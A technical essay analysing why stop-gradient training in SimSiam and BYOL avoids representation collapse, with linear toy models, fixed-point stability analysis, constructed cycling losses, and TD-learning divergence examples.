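Without its predictor, SimSiam does descend its nominal loss, at half speed. The two-weight model agrees. With p fixed at 1, the encoder's update becomes

dw/dt = −(ρ − τ)w

whereas the full gradient of ½E(wx − wy)² gives −2(ρ − τ)w. Either way, w decays to zero.

A model with one parameter can't fail the symmetry test, so a real encoder needs a separate check. Without a predictor, u = f(x), and for any two encoder parameters i and k the cross derivatives differ by

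E[∂f(y)/∂θₖ · ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ] − E[∂f(y)/∂θᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂θₖ]

Exchanging x and y turns one average into the other. If the pairs (x, y) and (y, x) are equally common, the difference is zero and the update is conservative.

The earlier argument adds the two halves of SimSiam's loss, so it applies only when each view serves as the target in turn. Chen and He pointed this out, yet their one-directional version also failed when they removed the predictor. The exchange argument explains this failure. SimSiam draws both views by the same random procedure, so the average update is half the full gradient even if only one view ever serves as the target. Symmetrizing the loss makes this true for each sampled pair as well.

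So stop-gradient alone doesn't break the symmetry. The predicting and target sides must also differ, as they do in SimSiam because of the predictor. Using a different augmentation recipe for each view could also break the symmetry, if the target always comes from the same recipe. With a linear encoder A, the update is −A(E[xxᵀ] − E[yxᵀ]), which is conservative only if E[yxᵀ] is symmetric. A recipe that always rotated y relative to x could make that matrix asymmetric.

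The rate −(ρ − τ)w explains two results about training without a predictor that seem to conflict. Tian and colleagues find that the encoder's weights shrink to zero, while Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, find that under squared error the representations don't move at all. Tian and colleagues keep the variation between views, so ρ exceeds τ. Halvagal and colleagues average over the random cropping and recolouring in a way that treats the two views as equal, which amounts to setting ρ = τ and makes the rate zero. Real views differ, so shrinkage is the more realistic prediction for squared error.

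### Adding the moving average

To include BYOL's moving average in the two-weight model, give the target its own weight c in place of w:

dw/dt = p(τc − ρpw)

dp/dt = w(τc − ρpw)

dc/dt = β(w − c)

Here β sets how quickly the average follows the encoder. Each entry below is the derivative of the row's rate with respect to the column's weight.

| | w | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| dw/dt | −ρp² | τc − 2ρpw | τp |
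| dp/dt | τc − 2ρpw | −ρw² | τw |
| dc/dt | β | 0 | −β |

The encoder and predictor now pass the test as a pair, since with c fixed they descend an ordinary loss, ½E(pwx − cy)². The asymmetry, τw, is now between the predictor and the average. Changing c alters the predictor's update, but changing p has no direct effect on the update to c. Because the second effect is zero, no positive step sizes can make the two equal.

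The same happens in a full-sized network. If ξ denotes the parameters of the averaged encoder, the predictor's update changes with ξ by E[J_ξ f(y)ᵀ J_ψ g(f(x))], but the update to ξ doesn't depend on ψ. This mismatch confirms the hypothesis in the joint form that Grill and colleagues stated. In their written proof, Ponce and colleagues compute the cross derivatives with the target's parameters equal to the encoder's, which is SimSiam's case. The zero in the table extends the argument to BYOL.

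Grill and colleagues also ran several reduced versions of BYOL, each for 300 passes through ImageNet:

| Target | Predictor | Is the average update a gradient? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Yes | No | 72.5% |
| Moving average | None | Not in general | 0.2% |
| Current encoder, blocked | Yes | No | 0.3% |
| Current encoder, blocked | Yes, with a higher learning rate | No | 66.5% |
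| Fixed random network | Yes | Yes | 18.8% |

Two of the updates that are not gradients fail completely. When the current encoder is the target, raising the predictor's learning rate is enough to make training work, although the update is still not the gradient of any loss. Evidently, once the symmetry is broken, training is no longer guaranteed to descend to the constant solution, but it can still end up there.

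A method can also descend a loss without collapsing. The fixed random network is an easy case, because a constant output doesn't minimize its loss. In a harder case, Chen and He removed the predictor and used a running average of each training image's representations as its target. In the squared-error form they analyse, the encoder moves toward the stored vectors and the stored vectors move toward the encoder's outputs. On average, both moves lower the same squared distance, so this is gradient descent with two step sizes on a loss that a constant output would minimize. It still reached 55.0% accuracy. BYOL averages the encoder's parameters instead of its outputs, and moving ξ toward θ need not reduce the mismatch.

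Updates that are the gradient of a loss can also lead to the wrong answer in problems where no constant solution is involved. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) works out the updates of MeanFlow, a method for training flow maps, for data with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With stop-gradient, the updates were not a gradient and led to the right answer from every direction. Without it, they were a gradient and led to a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 1.

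### Other losses, other networks

The proof assumes squared error, but the same steps work for any smooth loss l(u, t) between a prediction u and a target t. The remainder then contains the mixed second derivative of l in u and t. This derivative is zero everywhere only if l is a function of u plus a function of t, and such a loss wouldn't compare the prediction with the target. Absolute error, which Ponce and colleagues use in their video experiments, fits this argument less well because its mixed derivative is zero except where a prediction exactly equals its target.

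BYOL and SimSiam both scale their vectors to length 1, and Ponce and colleagues remark in a footnote that this doesn't change their conclusions. The cancellation still holds if u and t stand for the scaled vectors. The argument about the last layer needs a small change, because a vector of fixed length can only shift at right angles to itself. In three or more dimensions (BYOL's outputs have 256), some direction is always at right angles to both the prediction and the target, so the two shifts can still align.

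The two-weight model is no use for checking this, because a single number scaled to length 1 is just plus or minus 1. Two angles will do instead. Let the encoder output a unit vector in the plane at angle θ + a(x), where a(x) depends on the view, and let the predictor turn it by a further angle ψ. The nominal loss is

−E[cos(ψ + a(x) − a(y))]

and with the target blocked, both angles move at the rate −E[sin(ψ + a(x) − a(y))]. Changing ψ changes the rate of θ. Changing θ doesn't change the rate of ψ, since it turns the prediction and the target together. The gap between the cross derivatives is the average cosine itself, so here the asymmetry is largest when the predictions are best.

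Scaling has a larger effect on how the representations move. According to Halvagal and colleagues, under squared error each independent direction of the representation grows or shrinks on its own until the predictor multiplies it by 1, while the cosine loss couples the directions and only pushes those multipliers toward equality. They also predict that the cosine loss without a predictor avoids collapse but learns impractically slowly. Chen and He observed collapse in that case, and their experiment is the better guide to real encoders because the prediction is for linear networks with Gaussian inputs.

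Those encoders also don't strictly meet the proof's other assumptions. Most use the function max(0, z), which isn't smooth because it has a kink at zero. But for a finite dataset, the kinks only divide parameter space into regions, and asymmetry inside any one region is enough to rule out a smooth loss. The proof also assumes that the encoder ends in a linear layer, while SimSiam's ends in batch normalization, which rescales each output using the other images in the batch. Chen and He also trained a version without that last step, and it reached 67.4%, compared with 68.1% for the original, so the assumption excludes little that matters in practice.

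The theorem is about the average update, so it avoids the weakness of the one-transition argument for TD learning, where asymmetries in single steps can cancel in the average. But it sets no lower limit on the size of the asymmetry, because the remainder it guarantees shrinks with ε. For a particular encoder, the size has to be measured.

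## If a constant output minimizes the loss, where else can training settle?

A simple argument predicts that BYOL and SimSiam should fail:

1. A constant output gets the best possible loss.
2. Training lowers the loss.
3. Therefore training ends with a constant output.

Grill and colleagues raised this argument themselves when they introduced BYOL, and reported that none of their experiments ended that way. Premise 1 is true. Stop-gradient removes premise 2, because the updates follow a semi-gradient and the nominal loss can rise along the way. (Even for ordinary gradient descent, the conclusion needs an extra premise, that the loss has no other dip in which training could come to rest. The linear models below have no such dip, so for them the argument is sound as long as nobody adds a stop-gradient.)

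A constant output is still a fixed point, with or without stop-gradient. Every prediction equals its target, so the error is zero for every pair of views. Each update is an average of errors multiplied by derivatives, so it is zero too. Where else training can settle depends on whether there are other fixed points and which of them attract nearby runs.

### Fixed points of the two-weight model

The two-weight model is small enough to answer this completely. Its encoder multiplies a number by w, its predictor multiplies the result by p, and the data enter through ρ = E[x²] and τ = E[xy]. Weight decay of strength λ adds a steady pull toward zero:

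dw/dt = pw(τ − ρp) − λw

dp/dt = w²(τ − ρp) − λp

The origin is a fixed point. At any other fixed point w can't be zero, because the second equation would then shrink p to zero as well. So we can divide the first equation by w, which gives p(τ − ρp) = λ. Putting this into the second gives w² = p². The two weights therefore have the same size, and p solves

ρp² − τp + λ = 0

Ponce and colleagues plot this system for ρ = 3, τ = 2 and λ = 0.1. The solutions are then p ≈ 0.054 and p ≈ 0.612, and w can have either sign.

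A small change to the weights at a fixed point grows or shrinks exponentially, at rates equal to the eigenvalues of J, the matrix of derivatives of the update. If all the rates are negative, the fixed point is an attractor. If some are negative and some positive, it is a saddle, which training runs approach along some directions and move away from along others. The table assumes E[y²] = 3, which must hold if both views have the same distribution, and leaves the weight-decay penalty out of the loss.

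| Fixed point | Size of w | p | Growth rates of a nudge | Nominal loss | Squared error ÷ squared target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0 | 0 | −0.10, −0.10 | 0 | undefined |
| Saddle | 0.054 | 0.054 | +0.09, −0.20 | 0.004 | 93% |
| Attractor | 0.612 | 0.612 | −1.02, −0.20 | 0.314 | 56% |

So training can settle at a loss of 0.314, and will stay there, even though a loss of zero is available. Adding the weight-decay penalty widens the gap slightly, to 0.351 against zero.

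The attractor isn't a local minimum of the nominal loss. The predictor's update is a true gradient, so p has the best value for the current encoder, given the weight decay. But w is not at its best value, and if we removed the stop-gradient at this point, it would start shrinking at a rate of 1.09 and continue to zero.

The last column shows why the nominal loss is a poor guide here. At the origin, the loss is zero because the target is zero. From the saddle to the attractor, the loss rises by a factor of about 76 because the encoder's outputs get bigger. The predictions still improve in the sense that most people care about, since the error falls from 93% to 56% of the target's size. No linear prediction could get below 55.6% on these data.

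### Why both outcomes are stable

The term that makes the encoder grow is τpw, where both p and w are small near the origin. The weight decay term, λw, contains only one small number, so it is larger than τpw when the weights are small enough. At larger weights, τpw exceeds weight decay, and the encoder grows until the term −ρp²w is large enough to stop the growth at 0.612.

We can make this exact by tracking the difference between the squared weights. The terms that depend on the data cancel, which leaves

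d(w² − p²)/dt = −2λ(w² − p²)

So the two weights approach the same size whatever the data. Once they have it, and p is positive, only one equation remains:

dp/dt = −ρp(p − 0.054)(p − 0.612)

If p is below 0.054, it shrinks to zero, and if it is above 0.054, it moves to 0.612. Tian and colleagues derived the same cubic for each feature in their linear model of BYOL. In a run that starts at w = p = 0.1, the nominal loss rises from 0.013 to 0.314, about 24 times its starting value.

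When the weights start with different sizes, the border between the two basins is a curve through the saddle, and the size of the encoder alone doesn't decide the outcome. Take w = 0.01. With p = 0, the run collapses, since the predictor is too weak to make the encoder grow before weight decay shrinks both. With p = 0.5, the encoder grows more than tenfold while p decays, and the run escapes. With p = 2 it collapses again, because the predictions overshoot the targets and the quickest correction is to shrink w. (If the predictor starts at zero, the encoder needs to start at about 0.08 or more to escape.)

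The border depends on the weight decay λ. For small λ, the saddle is at roughly λ/τ, so halving the weight decay about halves the size below which equal weights collapse. Above λ = τ²/4ρ, which is 1/3 here, the quadratic has no real solutions and every run ends at the origin.

Grill and colleagues hypothesized that BYOL's collapsed equilibria exist but are unstable. Their argument assumes an optimal predictor, one that always makes the best guess at the target from the encoder's output. The encoder's update then reduces the part of the target that its output leaves unexplained, and a constant output leaves the most unexplained. This is a good reason to think a constant output fits any fixed target badly. But the argument doesn't account for weight decay, and in the two-weight model any positive amount of it makes the origin an attractor. Grill and colleagues never saw collapse, which is still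 compatible with the model because the collapsing region is small when the weight decay is small.

With no weight decay, the model comes closer to their hypothesis. The difference w² − p² stays constant throughout training. If the encoder starts out larger than the predictor, the difference is positive and w can never reach zero, so collapse is impossible. If the predictor learns α times as fast, the conserved quantity is w² − p²/α, and the condition for avoiding collapse loosens to w² > p²/α. Tian and colleagues use this to explain why a faster predictor made BYOL work without a moving average. They also point out that with a very fast predictor the encoder hardly learns, because its total growth in w² is the predictor's growth in p² divided by α.

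Weight decay makes the origin attract, but without it w can end up at almost any size, depending on the initial difference. With weight decay, the encoder's size comes to match the predictor's, which reflects how well one view predicts the other. Tian and colleagues found that on STL-10, a small image dataset, BYOL reached 74.5% accuracy with weight decay and 70.6% without it.

### Encoders with many inputs and outputs

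Ponce and colleagues study the general linear case, where the encoder is a matrix A, the predictor is a matrix B, and the encoder has more outputs than inputs. Their proof that the encoder always shrinks to zero without stop-gradient is short. With B fixed, doubling A quadruples the nominal loss, so moving downhill always includes some shrinking of A. In full,

½ d‖A‖²/dt = −E‖BAx − Ay‖² − λ‖A‖²

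Neither term on the right can be positive, so A decays at least as fast as e^(−λt). The argument from the start of the section holds here, since training lowers the loss and cannot settle anywhere else.

Adding the stop-gradient changes only the first term, which becomes

−E[(BAx − Ay) · BAx]

This is positive whenever the predictions point roughly toward their targets but fall short of them, and the encoder can then grow.

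With stop-gradient, there can also be full-rank equilibria, fixed points at which the encoder keeps information about every direction of the input. They depend on A only through the matrix S = AᵀA, which has to satisfy

(ΣS + λI)(SΣ + λI) = TᵀST, where Σ = E[xxᵀ] and T = E[yxᵀ]

For a single input, this becomes (ρw² + λ)² = τ²w², which is another form of the earlier quadratic. Ponce and colleagues prove that solutions exist if the weight decay is weak enough, though the data may first need an arbitrarily small change. The moving-average method has the same equilibria, because the average stays fixed only when it equals the encoder.

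They also make the stronger claim that if training converges, the solution is in general not a collapsed one, but the proof doesn't support this. It constructs a full-rank equilibrium that is not a critical point of the nominal loss, which shows only that training can settle somewhere useful. Training could still settle at zero, and in the linear case with weight decay the origin is always an attractor.

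Their own simulations illustrate the difference. For a single input and two outputs, the nonzero equilibria form two circles around the origin, and with the values used above their radii are 0.054 and 0.612. In 10,000 trials with random data statistics, weight decay and starting points, every run converged:

| Method | Ended on the outer circle | Ended at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | 82.0% | 18.0% |
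| Moving average | 92.8% | 7.2% |

No run ended on the inner circle, as one would expect of saddles.

These percentages depend on the parameters and starting points sampled. Ponce and colleagues drew ρ between 0 and 3, τ between −1 and 1, and λ between 0.01 and 0.1. Over those ranges, only about 48% of draws satisfy τ² ≥ 4ρλ, the condition for any nonzero equilibrium to exist. Stop-gradient could not have avoided collapse in 82% of trials if they included all draws, so the trials presumably excluded draws with no nonzero equilibrium. The coordinates of the starting points had a variance of 1, which put most of the points far outside the inner circle. Smaller starting weights would have produced more collapse.

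One plausible reason the moving average does better is that the target lags behind the encoder. When the encoder starts to shrink, the target stays large for a while and pulls the encoder back.

### Are the useful equilibria stable?

A useful equilibrium helps little if a small disturbance can push training away from it. Ponce and colleagues claim that the equilibria are in general asymptotically stable, meaning that any run starting close enough to an equilibrium converges to that same equilibrium. This can't be right as stated, for two reasons.

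The smaller problem is that nonzero equilibria are not isolated. Rotating all the representations by the same rotation and adjusting the predictor to match turns predictions and targets together, so every error keeps its length and an equilibrium stays an equilibrium. This is why the simulations show whole circles of equilibria. A run moved from one point on the circle to a neighbouring one stays there. At best, the family as a whole is stable, and a disturbed run comes back to some member of it. The proof sets aside these neutral directions, where a nudge neither grows nor shrinks, as something that "should not happen generically". But with two or more outputs, rotation creates them at every nonzero equilibrium.

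For practical purposes this hardly matters, since a classifier trained on rotated representations does equally well.

The larger problem is that some of the families are saddles, even with more than one input. Ponce and colleagues acknowledge this for a single input, where the inner circle is unstable, but write that it never happens with more. In one counterexample, the data have two uncorrelated features, both with ρ = 3, one with τ = 2 and the other with τ = 1.8. Each feature has its own encoder output and its own predictor weight, and a third output stays at zero so that there are more outputs than inputs. The features then don't affect each other, and each one follows the two-weight model. Suppose the stronger feature is at its outer value, 0.612, and the weaker one is at its inner value, 0.062. Neither feature has disappeared, so this is a full-rank equilibrium. But a small change to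 the weaker feature grows at a rate of about 0.09, and the feature either collapses or moves to its outer value.

A slight change in the data moves the equilibrium and changes the growth rate only slightly. The rate of 0.09 therefore stays positive for all sufficiently similar datasets, and they have a saddle too. So this dataset isn't one of the exceptions that the phrase "in general" allows for.

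The error is in one step of the proof. Suppose a disturbance D of the encoder grows at rate μ. In the case that matters, the equations reduce to

Nᵀ = −(W + μI)ADᵀ

where N collects several terms that depend on D, and W = AΣAᵀ + λI has only positive eigenvalues. The proof then picks a vector u for which Nᵀu is zero but ADᵀu is not, and deduces from it that μ is negative. It assumes that such a u generically exists, on the grounds that there is no reason for the two matrices to send the same vectors to zero. But the equation above is a reason. If μ is positive, W + μI is invertible, so Nᵀu can be zero only if ADᵀu is zero as well. The vector u therefore never exists for a growing disturbance, which is the only kind that the proof needs to rule out.

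A later paper by three of the same researchers gives a better account. Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026), in *PEIRA*, analyse a variant in which the predictor is linear and always optimal, while the encoders can be any functions with finite average squared output. The role of the separate features falls to the canonical directions of the data, which are pairs of functions, one of each view, that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. If a pair has correlation c, its size at an equilibrium is zero or one of

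½[c ± √(c² − 4λ)]

up to a constant factor. This is the two-weight formula with ρ = 1 and τ = c.

Of all these combinations, only some are stable. Every direction that the encoder keeps has to be at its outer value, and the kept directions have to be the most strongly correlated ones. So a mixed equilibrium like the one above is unstable. (Their definition of stability requires only that no small disturbance grows, so it leaves room for neutral drift along a family.)

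The two-feature example shows why training keeps the strongest directions. Suppose the encoder has kept only the weaker feature, at its outer value of 0.538. If the output that carries it picks up a trace of the stronger feature, the trace grows at a rate of 0.538 × (2 − 1.8), or about 0.11, and the stronger feature starts to replace the weaker one. If the encoder has kept only the stronger feature, the rate is negative, and a trace of the weaker feature decays.

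Training can also settle at a partial collapse. Arbel and colleagues prove that, in their variant, encoders that keep only some of the leading directions are stable, as is the encoder that keeps none. Stop-gradient training can therefore end with a full set of features, some of them, or none, depending largely on where it starts. This motivated PEIRA, their alternative training method, which has an explicit loss. As long as the regularization isn't too strong, a constant zero output doesn't minimize that loss, and the method's only stable equilibria are the loss's global minimizers.

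### What happens in real networks

The linear models predict that removing the stop-gradient leads to collapse and that keeping it makes the outcome depend on where training starts. One can check both predictions on real encoders.

Chen and He's ImageNet ablation isolates the effect of the stop-gradient by comparing two 100-epoch runs that differed only in whether they used it. Without it, the loss reached −1, its lowest possible value, and accuracy fell from 67.7% to chance. Ranking the two encoders by their loss therefore could not have put the more accurate one first.

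The spread of the outputs, unlike the loss, distinguishes the good encoder from one with constant output. Spread here means the standard deviation of each coordinate across images, averaged over the coordinates, after every output vector is scaled to length 1. If the vectors point evenly in all directions, the spread should be about 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates, which is about 0.022 for SimSiam's d = 2048. The spread stayed near that value in the run with stop-gradient and fell to zero in the run without it.

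Both runs had the same predictor, batch normalization and scaling, so none of these is enough by itself to prevent collapse. Batch normalization doesn't seem to be necessary either. When Chen and He removed it from the predictor and the last layers of the encoder, accuracy dropped to 34.6%, but the outputs did not collapse.

Their run with the predictor frozen at its random starting weights failed differently. Accuracy was only 1.5%, but the loss stayed high and training never converged, so the run did not reach the trivial minimum.

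The same contrast appears in a much smaller experiment. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to match each image's representation to a vector for its label. The label vectors were also learned, so training could trivially reach zero loss by making them all equal. Without stop-gradient, the loss kept dropping and the closest pair of label vectors kept moving closer together, while training accuracy rose and later fell. With stop-gradient, the loss levelled off at a much higher value, accuracy stayed high, and the label vectors stayed apart.

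These curves come from one run of 200 epochs, and Yao and colleagues caution that random noise in the updates could still cause an occasional collapse in longer training. That fits with there being two basins, since large enough noise can move a run from one to the other. In their theoretical model, collapse starts with the samples that the network can't fit consistently, and stop-gradient helps by creating fixed points where the label vectors stay separate.

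The evidence on starting points is less direct but agrees with the theory. Arbel and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights from 1 down to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. At the smaller scales, their stop-gradient method's representation lost many dimensions, while PEIRA's kept a substantial number at every scale.

Tian and colleagues saw partial collapse within a single run when they trained BYOL on STL-10 with a linear predictor. During training, the encoder's outputs varied more and more in some directions, while their variation in others shrank toward zero. In another experiment, they set the predictor directly from the strength of the variation in each direction instead of training it. When they first subtracted 0.1 from every strength, so that the predictor ignored the weak directions, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 46.6% and varied widely between runs.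 They suggest that many weak features had become trapped in the collapsed basin. Similarly, when p = 0 in the two-weight model, only weight decay acts on w, so w shrinks toward zero.

The theory covers linear predictors and smooth, noiseless training, so it doesn't establish that a large network has the same set of fixed points. A real run may not settle at all. In a video experiment by Ponce and colleagues, the parameters were still changing after 300,000 steps.

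## Can such training go round in circles or diverge?

Parameters that never stop changing may be cycling, diverging to infinity, or only fluctuating because each step uses a random batch. They cannot cycle under gradient descent with very small steps.

### Why a gradient flow can't circle

A gradient flow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) can't return to a point it has left, because its loss falls for as long as the parameters move. The drop over a time T is

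L(θ(0)) − L(θ(T)) = ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇L‖² dt

Under gradient flow, the loss falls whenever the gradient is nonzero. If the parameters followed a closed path, the loss would return to its starting value, so the gradient would have to be zero throughout and the parameters could never have moved. A Lyapunov function rules out cycles in the same way.

The same integral limits how far the parameters can move in time T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of their path is at most √(TΔL), where ΔL is the drop in loss. If the loss has a lower bound, the distance travelled grows no faster than √T, so the parameters can't keep moving at a steady speed forever. They can still diverge. This can happen when the loss has no lower bound, as with −θ², but also when it has one. Descending e^(−θ), for example, sends θ to infinity more and more slowly.

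Real training takes finite steps, so even updates that follow a true gradient can oscillate. On the loss ½θ², a step size of 2 makes θ alternate between 1 and −1 forever, and a larger one makes it diverge. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, can cause oscillation at ordinary step sizes too. With a step size of 0.1 and nine tenths of the previous step carried over, θ starts at 1, passes zero on the fifth step, and reaches −0.60 before turning back. So the loss can go up and down even when the update is a gradient.

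### A loss that training circles

Here is a constructed example, not a loss that anyone trains with:

½(x − sg(x + y))² + ½(y − sg(y − x))²

With the targets held constant, the derivative is −y with respect to x, and x with respect to y. The flow is therefore

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x

which carries the parameters clockwise around the origin, one lap every 2π units of time. This is the rotating field from the earlier recipe for turning any field into a stop-gradient loss, so the nominal loss, ½(x² + y²), never changes.

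A finite step leaves the circle along its tangent and lands slightly outside it, so each step of size η multiplies the nominal loss by 1 + η². Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the parameters make about 16 laps in 1,000 steps, and the loss grows from 0.5 to about 10,500. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop the circling. Ten thousand steps of size 0.01 cover the same amount of time and raise the loss only to 1.36, but the parameters still make about 16 laps. If the step size decays so that the sum of the squared steps is finite while the sum of the steps is not, the orbit approaches a finite size and the parameters keep going round it.

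Freezing the target, training until the loss reaches zero, and only then refreshing the target does not fix this. Each stage is ordinary gradient descent on an ordinary loss, but it takes the parameters from (x, y) to (x + y, y − x), which rotates them by 45 degrees about the origin and multiplies their distance from it by √2. The loss falls to zero in every stage, then jumps at the refresh to twice its value at the start of that stage.

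| How the example is trained | Path of the parameters | Nominal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous flow | Circle | Stays at 0.5 |
| Steps of 0.1 | Outward spiral | Grows 1.01-fold per step |
| Target frozen until fitted, then refreshed | Outward, turning 45° per refresh | Doubles per refresh |
| Steps of 0.1, stop-gradient removed | Straight to the origin | Shrinks to 0.81 of its value per step |

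A moving-average target doesn't help here either. Its lag turns the circle into an outward spiral, even in continuous time, no matter how quickly the average follows the parameters.

The circle in this example is fragile, since any small push inward or outward destroys it. To get one that attracts training, add the pull (1 − r²)(x, y) to the update, where r is the distance from the origin:

dx/dt = y + (1 − r²)x, dy/dt = −x + (1 − r²)y

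The rotation doesn't affect r, so dr/dt = r(1 − r²). Inside the circle r = 1 the parameters move outward, and outside it they move inward. A small deviation from the circle shrinks at a rate of 2. The corresponding stop-gradient loss has the nominal value

½r²(1 + (1 − r²)²)

The nominal loss is zero only at the origin, yet training moves away from the origin from every nearby starting point. In a run that starts at r = 0.1, the nominal loss rises from about 0.01 to ½, and the parameters nearly reach the circle before completing a lap. The cycle also persists with finite steps. With η = 0.1, the parameters settle into a slightly wider orbit at r ≈ 1.025.

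The nominal loss is constant on that circle, so its curve looks exactly like that of a converged run. The parameters keep moving without slowing down, but one has to look at them to notice.

### How TD learning diverges

Divergence has been documented for longer than circling, mostly in TD learning. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives an example with only two states. The first state always leads to the second, which always leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The states have features 1 and 2 and share a single weight w, so their estimated values are w and 2w, which are exactly right when w = 0.

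Suppose training updates only the first state, with a discount of 0.9. The target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w and the estimate is w, which leaves a gap of 0.8w. With a step size of 0.1, each update is

w ← w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w

So if w starts at 1, it is about 2,200 after 100 updates. As in the earlier example with a target of 2θ, each step raises the target by more than it raises the estimate. Training again descends a function with no minimum, here −0.4w².

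Updating the second state as well pulls w back, because its target of 1.8w is below its estimate of 2w. But the pull is weak. If both states get equal weight, w still diverges whenever the discount is above 5/6. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found the same threshold for a different procedure, which refits both estimates by least squares before it computes new targets. Each refit multiplies w by 6/5 of the discount. A program that really moved through these states would spend almost all its time in the second one, and its updates would bring w to zero. The divergence depends on training from a different mix of states, as happens in off-policy learning, where a program learns about one way of acting from data that another way of acting produced. (Linear TD has a convergence guarantee when the data match the behaviour, for reasons that the next section gives.)

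A larger example from Baird (1995) shows that extra parameters don't solve the problem. It has seven states and eight weights. The estimate for each of the first six states is 2wᵢ + w₈, where wᵢ is that state's own weight, and the estimate for the seventh is w₇ + 2w₈. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, the rewards are all zero, and the discount is 0.99. With more weights than states, the estimates can take any values, including the correct ones.

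Training nevertheless diverges when every state is updated equally often. To see why, start the first six weights equal, and let U be the estimate for the first six states and V the estimate for the seventh. The average update moves them at the rates

dU/dt = (−10U + 9.88V)/7

dV/dt = (−12U + 11.83V)/7

If V is somewhat larger than U, the updates at six states raise the shared weight w₈. Because w₈ counts twice in V, this also raises the target for all six. Only the update at the seventh state lowers V, and it does so very little because its target is 99% of its own estimate. The result is exponential growth at a rate of about 0.24. This growth doesn't depend on randomness, and a smaller step size only delays it.

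Neither example involves rotation, but some TD problems combine growth with rotation. *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (2026) gives an example for differential TD, a variant that measures rewards relative to their long-run average. As the setting that controls how fast the estimate of that average changes is raised, training goes from stable to unstable and back to stable. Near the two thresholds, the size of the value estimates swings up and down as it slowly grows or shrinks. Exactly at the thresholds, the critical growth rates are purely imaginary, so in the smooth approximation the corresponding part of the estimates circles without growing or shrinking.

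Training can diverge even on on-policy data if the value estimate is nonlinear. In *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning*, Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues (2026) reran a known three-state example in which the model's possible estimates lie along a spiral with the correct answer at its centre. For any estimate on the spiral, the target is half as far from the centre and 60 degrees further round. Because the estimate can't leave the spiral to reach the target, each update moves it along the spiral in the target's direction. If that direction leads outward, the estimate moves away from the centre at every step. Reversing the spiral makes the same update converge.

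### What steadies TD

The usual engineering remedy is to compute targets from a slowly updated copy of the parameters. In the two-state example, let a copy c follow w at rate β:

dw/dt = 1.8c − w, dc/dt = β(w − c)

For every positive β, w and c still grow together. At β = 0.1 they grow at a rate of about 0.07 instead of 0.8, so the copy slows the divergence but does not prevent it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about a related family of methods, in which the slow copy makes the updates steadier but does not change where they end up.

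*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a more hopeful theorem, according to which TD becomes stable, even off-policy and with nonlinear estimates, if one refreshes the copy rarely enough. The theorem must depend on conditions that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example violates, because their procedure fits the estimates completely before each refresh, which is the extreme case of refreshing rarely, and it still diverges.

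A penalty that pulls the weights toward zero can stop the divergence but also change the solution. In the two-state example with updates to the first state only, any penalty of strength above 0.8 makes w converge to zero, which happens to be correct there. If leaving the first state instead earns a reward of 1 and the true values are −1.25 and −2.5, w = −1.25 would fit them exactly, but training with a penalty of strength 1 settles at w = 5.

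In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) prove a convergence result for two-layer neural networks in the limit of very many neurons. They add random noise to the updates and penalize large weights. If the target were frozen, training would then approach a single best distribution of weights at some minimum rate. Because the target actually changes with the network, they also bound how strongly a change in the network shifts the target. If the minimum rate is larger than this bound, training converges exponentially fast to a unique fixed point.

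The two-state example works the same way. With a penalty of strength λ, w relaxes toward a frozen target at a rate of 1 + λ, while the target moves 1.8 times as far as w does, so training converges if 1 + λ exceeds 1.8. Strong regularization therefore makes convergence easier to guarantee, but it also makes the answer less reliable, because the noise and the penalty introduce error. Settai and colleagues also bound this error. When the network can represent the true values, the bound contains the factor √(τ/(1 − γ)), where τ is the noise level, and it gets looser as the discount γ approaches 1.

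Gradient TD methods give the update a real objective. They estimate the missing part of the gradient with a second set of learned weights, so they don't need two independent samples of the next state. Yao (2023) notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that they converge on Baird's example, but very slowly. This slowness is probably one reason few people use them.

Vincent and colleagues narrowed this gap. Their method trains a chain of value estimates, each fitted to a target computed from the one before. It also sends gradients into those targets, so each estimate is also trained to be an easier target for the next. On ten Atari games, it scored 20% higher than deep Q-learning over the whole of training, while an earlier gradient method reached only about 70% of deep Q-learning's score. On these games, then, a method can have the guarantee of a real objective without learning more slowly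 than deep Q-learning.

### Why a blocked target resembles a second player

Rotation is much more familiar from games between learners. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) defines such a game as a set of players who each control some of the parameters and each have their own loss. The players simultaneously update their own parameters by gradient descent on their own losses. The combined update need not be the gradient of any single function, even though each player's part is a gradient.

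In their simplest example, one player changes x to lower xy and the other changes y to lower −xy. This gives dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, which trace the circle constructed earlier in the opposite direction. While x and y are both positive, the first player lowers x and the second raises y. Once x is negative, the second player lowers y instead. Unless they start at the origin, the players keep circling it and never settle.

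Balduzzi and colleagues split the derivative matrix into its symmetric and antisymmetric parts. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, they call the game a potential game, and all the players together descend one function. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, they call it a Hamiltonian game, after the equations that describe a frictionless pendulum. They prove that half the squared speed of the parameters stays constant in a Hamiltonian game. This quantity is the nominal loss in the recipe that turns a field into a stop-gradient loss, so pure rotation produces a perfectly flat loss curve.

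Conflict alone doesn't cause rotation. Suppose one player adjusts x to lower x² + y² and the other adjusts y to raise it. Their interests are exactly opposed, but their combined updates are gradient descent on x² − y², so x goes to zero and y goes to infinity without any rotation.

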